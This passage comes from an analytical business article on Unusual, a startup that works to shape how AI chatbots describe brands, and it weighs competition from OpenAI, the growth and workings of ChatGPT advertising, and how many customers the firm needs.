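A free tool from OpenAI would be a more serious threat. Unusual has to guess what buyers ask, while OpenAI has the real conversations. Google has long given website owners free reports on the searches that lead people to their pages. If OpenAI gave companies similar figures on how often ChatGPT recommends them and for which kinds of questions, few would pay for an outside estimate.

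OpenAI is already building measurement tools for advertisers. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisers can send their sales data to OpenAI's ad system and use outside firms to trace purchases back to ads. Extending these tools to unpaid recommendations would take little extra technical work, but OpenAI might have less commercial reason to do it, because it would help companies gain customers without paying OpenAI.

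An outside firm would still have the advantage of being able to compare AI services. OpenAI has no reason to report how Claude describes a brand, and ChatFeatured's customers want that information enough that the company can charge extra for tracking Claude. Companies may also prefer advice from someone who isn't selling them ads.

Customers could do the work themselves. Seer Interactive dealt with the complaint about its staff turnover without hiring a specialist, though Seer is itself a marketing agency. A software company could pay $95 a month for tracking, ask its own engineers how the product handles security, and have a chatbot draft the page. McKinsey found that only 16 percent of brands systematically track how they do in AI search. That could mean there is a large untapped market, or that most companies haven't yet tried the cheap options.

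Unusual also has to give customers a reason to stay once it has written their reference manual. It helps that AI answers are unstable, because even a page that works, as Seer's did, may need regular updates to keep its citations.

### Advertising beside the answer

Companies can now pay to appear in ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with American users of its free version and its Go plan. It labelled the ads and placed them below the answer, as Chu and Hou describe.

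OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. The company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, reported ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By early December the rate was $3 billion, according to OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, quoted in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Friar was describing the pace after the Cyber Monday shopping peak on 30 November. The rate before the holidays, $2 billion, is probably a better guide to an ordinary month.

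More than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns on ChatGPT, and ads are available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* compares the 100,000 with 20,000 in late August. This comparison may exaggerate the growth, since OpenAI's newer figure counts every advertiser that has ever run a campaign. The Information also gives a total of 83 countries, but its earlier count of 63 plus the 26 new ones makes 89.

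OpenAI uses one system to choose the ads and another to write the answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match. A language model also interprets the conversation and suggests ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that an auction then helps decide which ads appear.

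OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, a company can't fix a bad description by buying ads. Suppose ChatGPT tells a bank that Reducto is best for startups, and an ad below the answer promotes Reducto to large enterprises. The answer has given the bank a reason to ignore the ad. A company that spends heavily on ads therefore has more reason to care about the text above them. Chu and Hou similarly argue that improving the answer can be worth more than a paid placement beneath it.

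Ads may also miss many of the people Unusual's customers want to reach. The February test covered only the free and Go plans, and an employee choosing software for a large company may well use a business account. If business accounts continue to have no ads, brands can reach that buyer inside ChatGPT only through its answers.

But ads compete for the same marketing budget, and their results are easier to count. Companies that work with OpenAI report good results, though these are selected successes. WeightWatchers, for example, paid 15.3 percent less for each new customer through ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search, according to the measurement firm DV Rockerbox. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) says some agencies complained on LinkedIn in August that they saw no results from the ads.

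Even so, a marketing director can compare Unusual's price with the price of ads. If ads bring in potential customers for $200 each, spending the $42,000 a year that Unusual seems to charge on ads would bring in 210. The director could reasonably ask whether Unusual's pages would bring in as many. Unusual could answer that its pages may keep working after a client stops paying, while ads disappear at once, but it hasn't published figures to support that comparison.

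### How many customers would be enough?

Investors in this market expect marketing budgets to follow buyers from search engines to chatbots. Peter Deng of Felicis Ventures, a former product leader at ChatGPT, invested in Evertune and called it "ahead of the market" in adapting to changes in consumer behaviour. Deng has money at stake, but customers are spending too, as Peec's revenue shows. SEO offers a precedent, since companies have paid for it for decades even though Google sells ads beside its results, keeps changing its ranking and offers free tools.

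The case for Unusual in particular is that tracking will become cheap while changing how AI models describe a brand will remain difficult. Peec's $95 plan suggests that tracking is already getting cheaper. For a company whose product AI models describe inaccurately, winning back one large contract could pay for several years of Unusual's service.

Skeptics can accept that companies are buying and still doubt that the service works. A marketing department may try a new product for a year because its competitors have, then cancel when it can't find any extra sales. Martinez found no technique that had a stable effect across AI services, either on whether the services find a page or on what users do next. And if every competitor publishes better pages, each may pay more to stay where it was. SEO is a precedent for this too, since paying for it has never guaranteed a lasting place at the top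 of search results.

How much these doubts matter depends on how large Unusual needs to become. A team of four paid at the middle of its advertised salary range costs about $690,000 a year. Seventeen customers at $42,000 each would cover that, not counting the surveys and other expenses. Unusual claimed "dozens" of customers in January, so if most of them pay around that price, it may already be close to supporting itself.

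Venture investors usually hope for much more. To match Peec's $20 million in revenue, Unusual would need about 480 customers at the same price. Peec can add a customer without adding much work, but Unusual assigns strategists to groups of clients. If each strategist could handle ten clients, Unusual would need 48 strategists.
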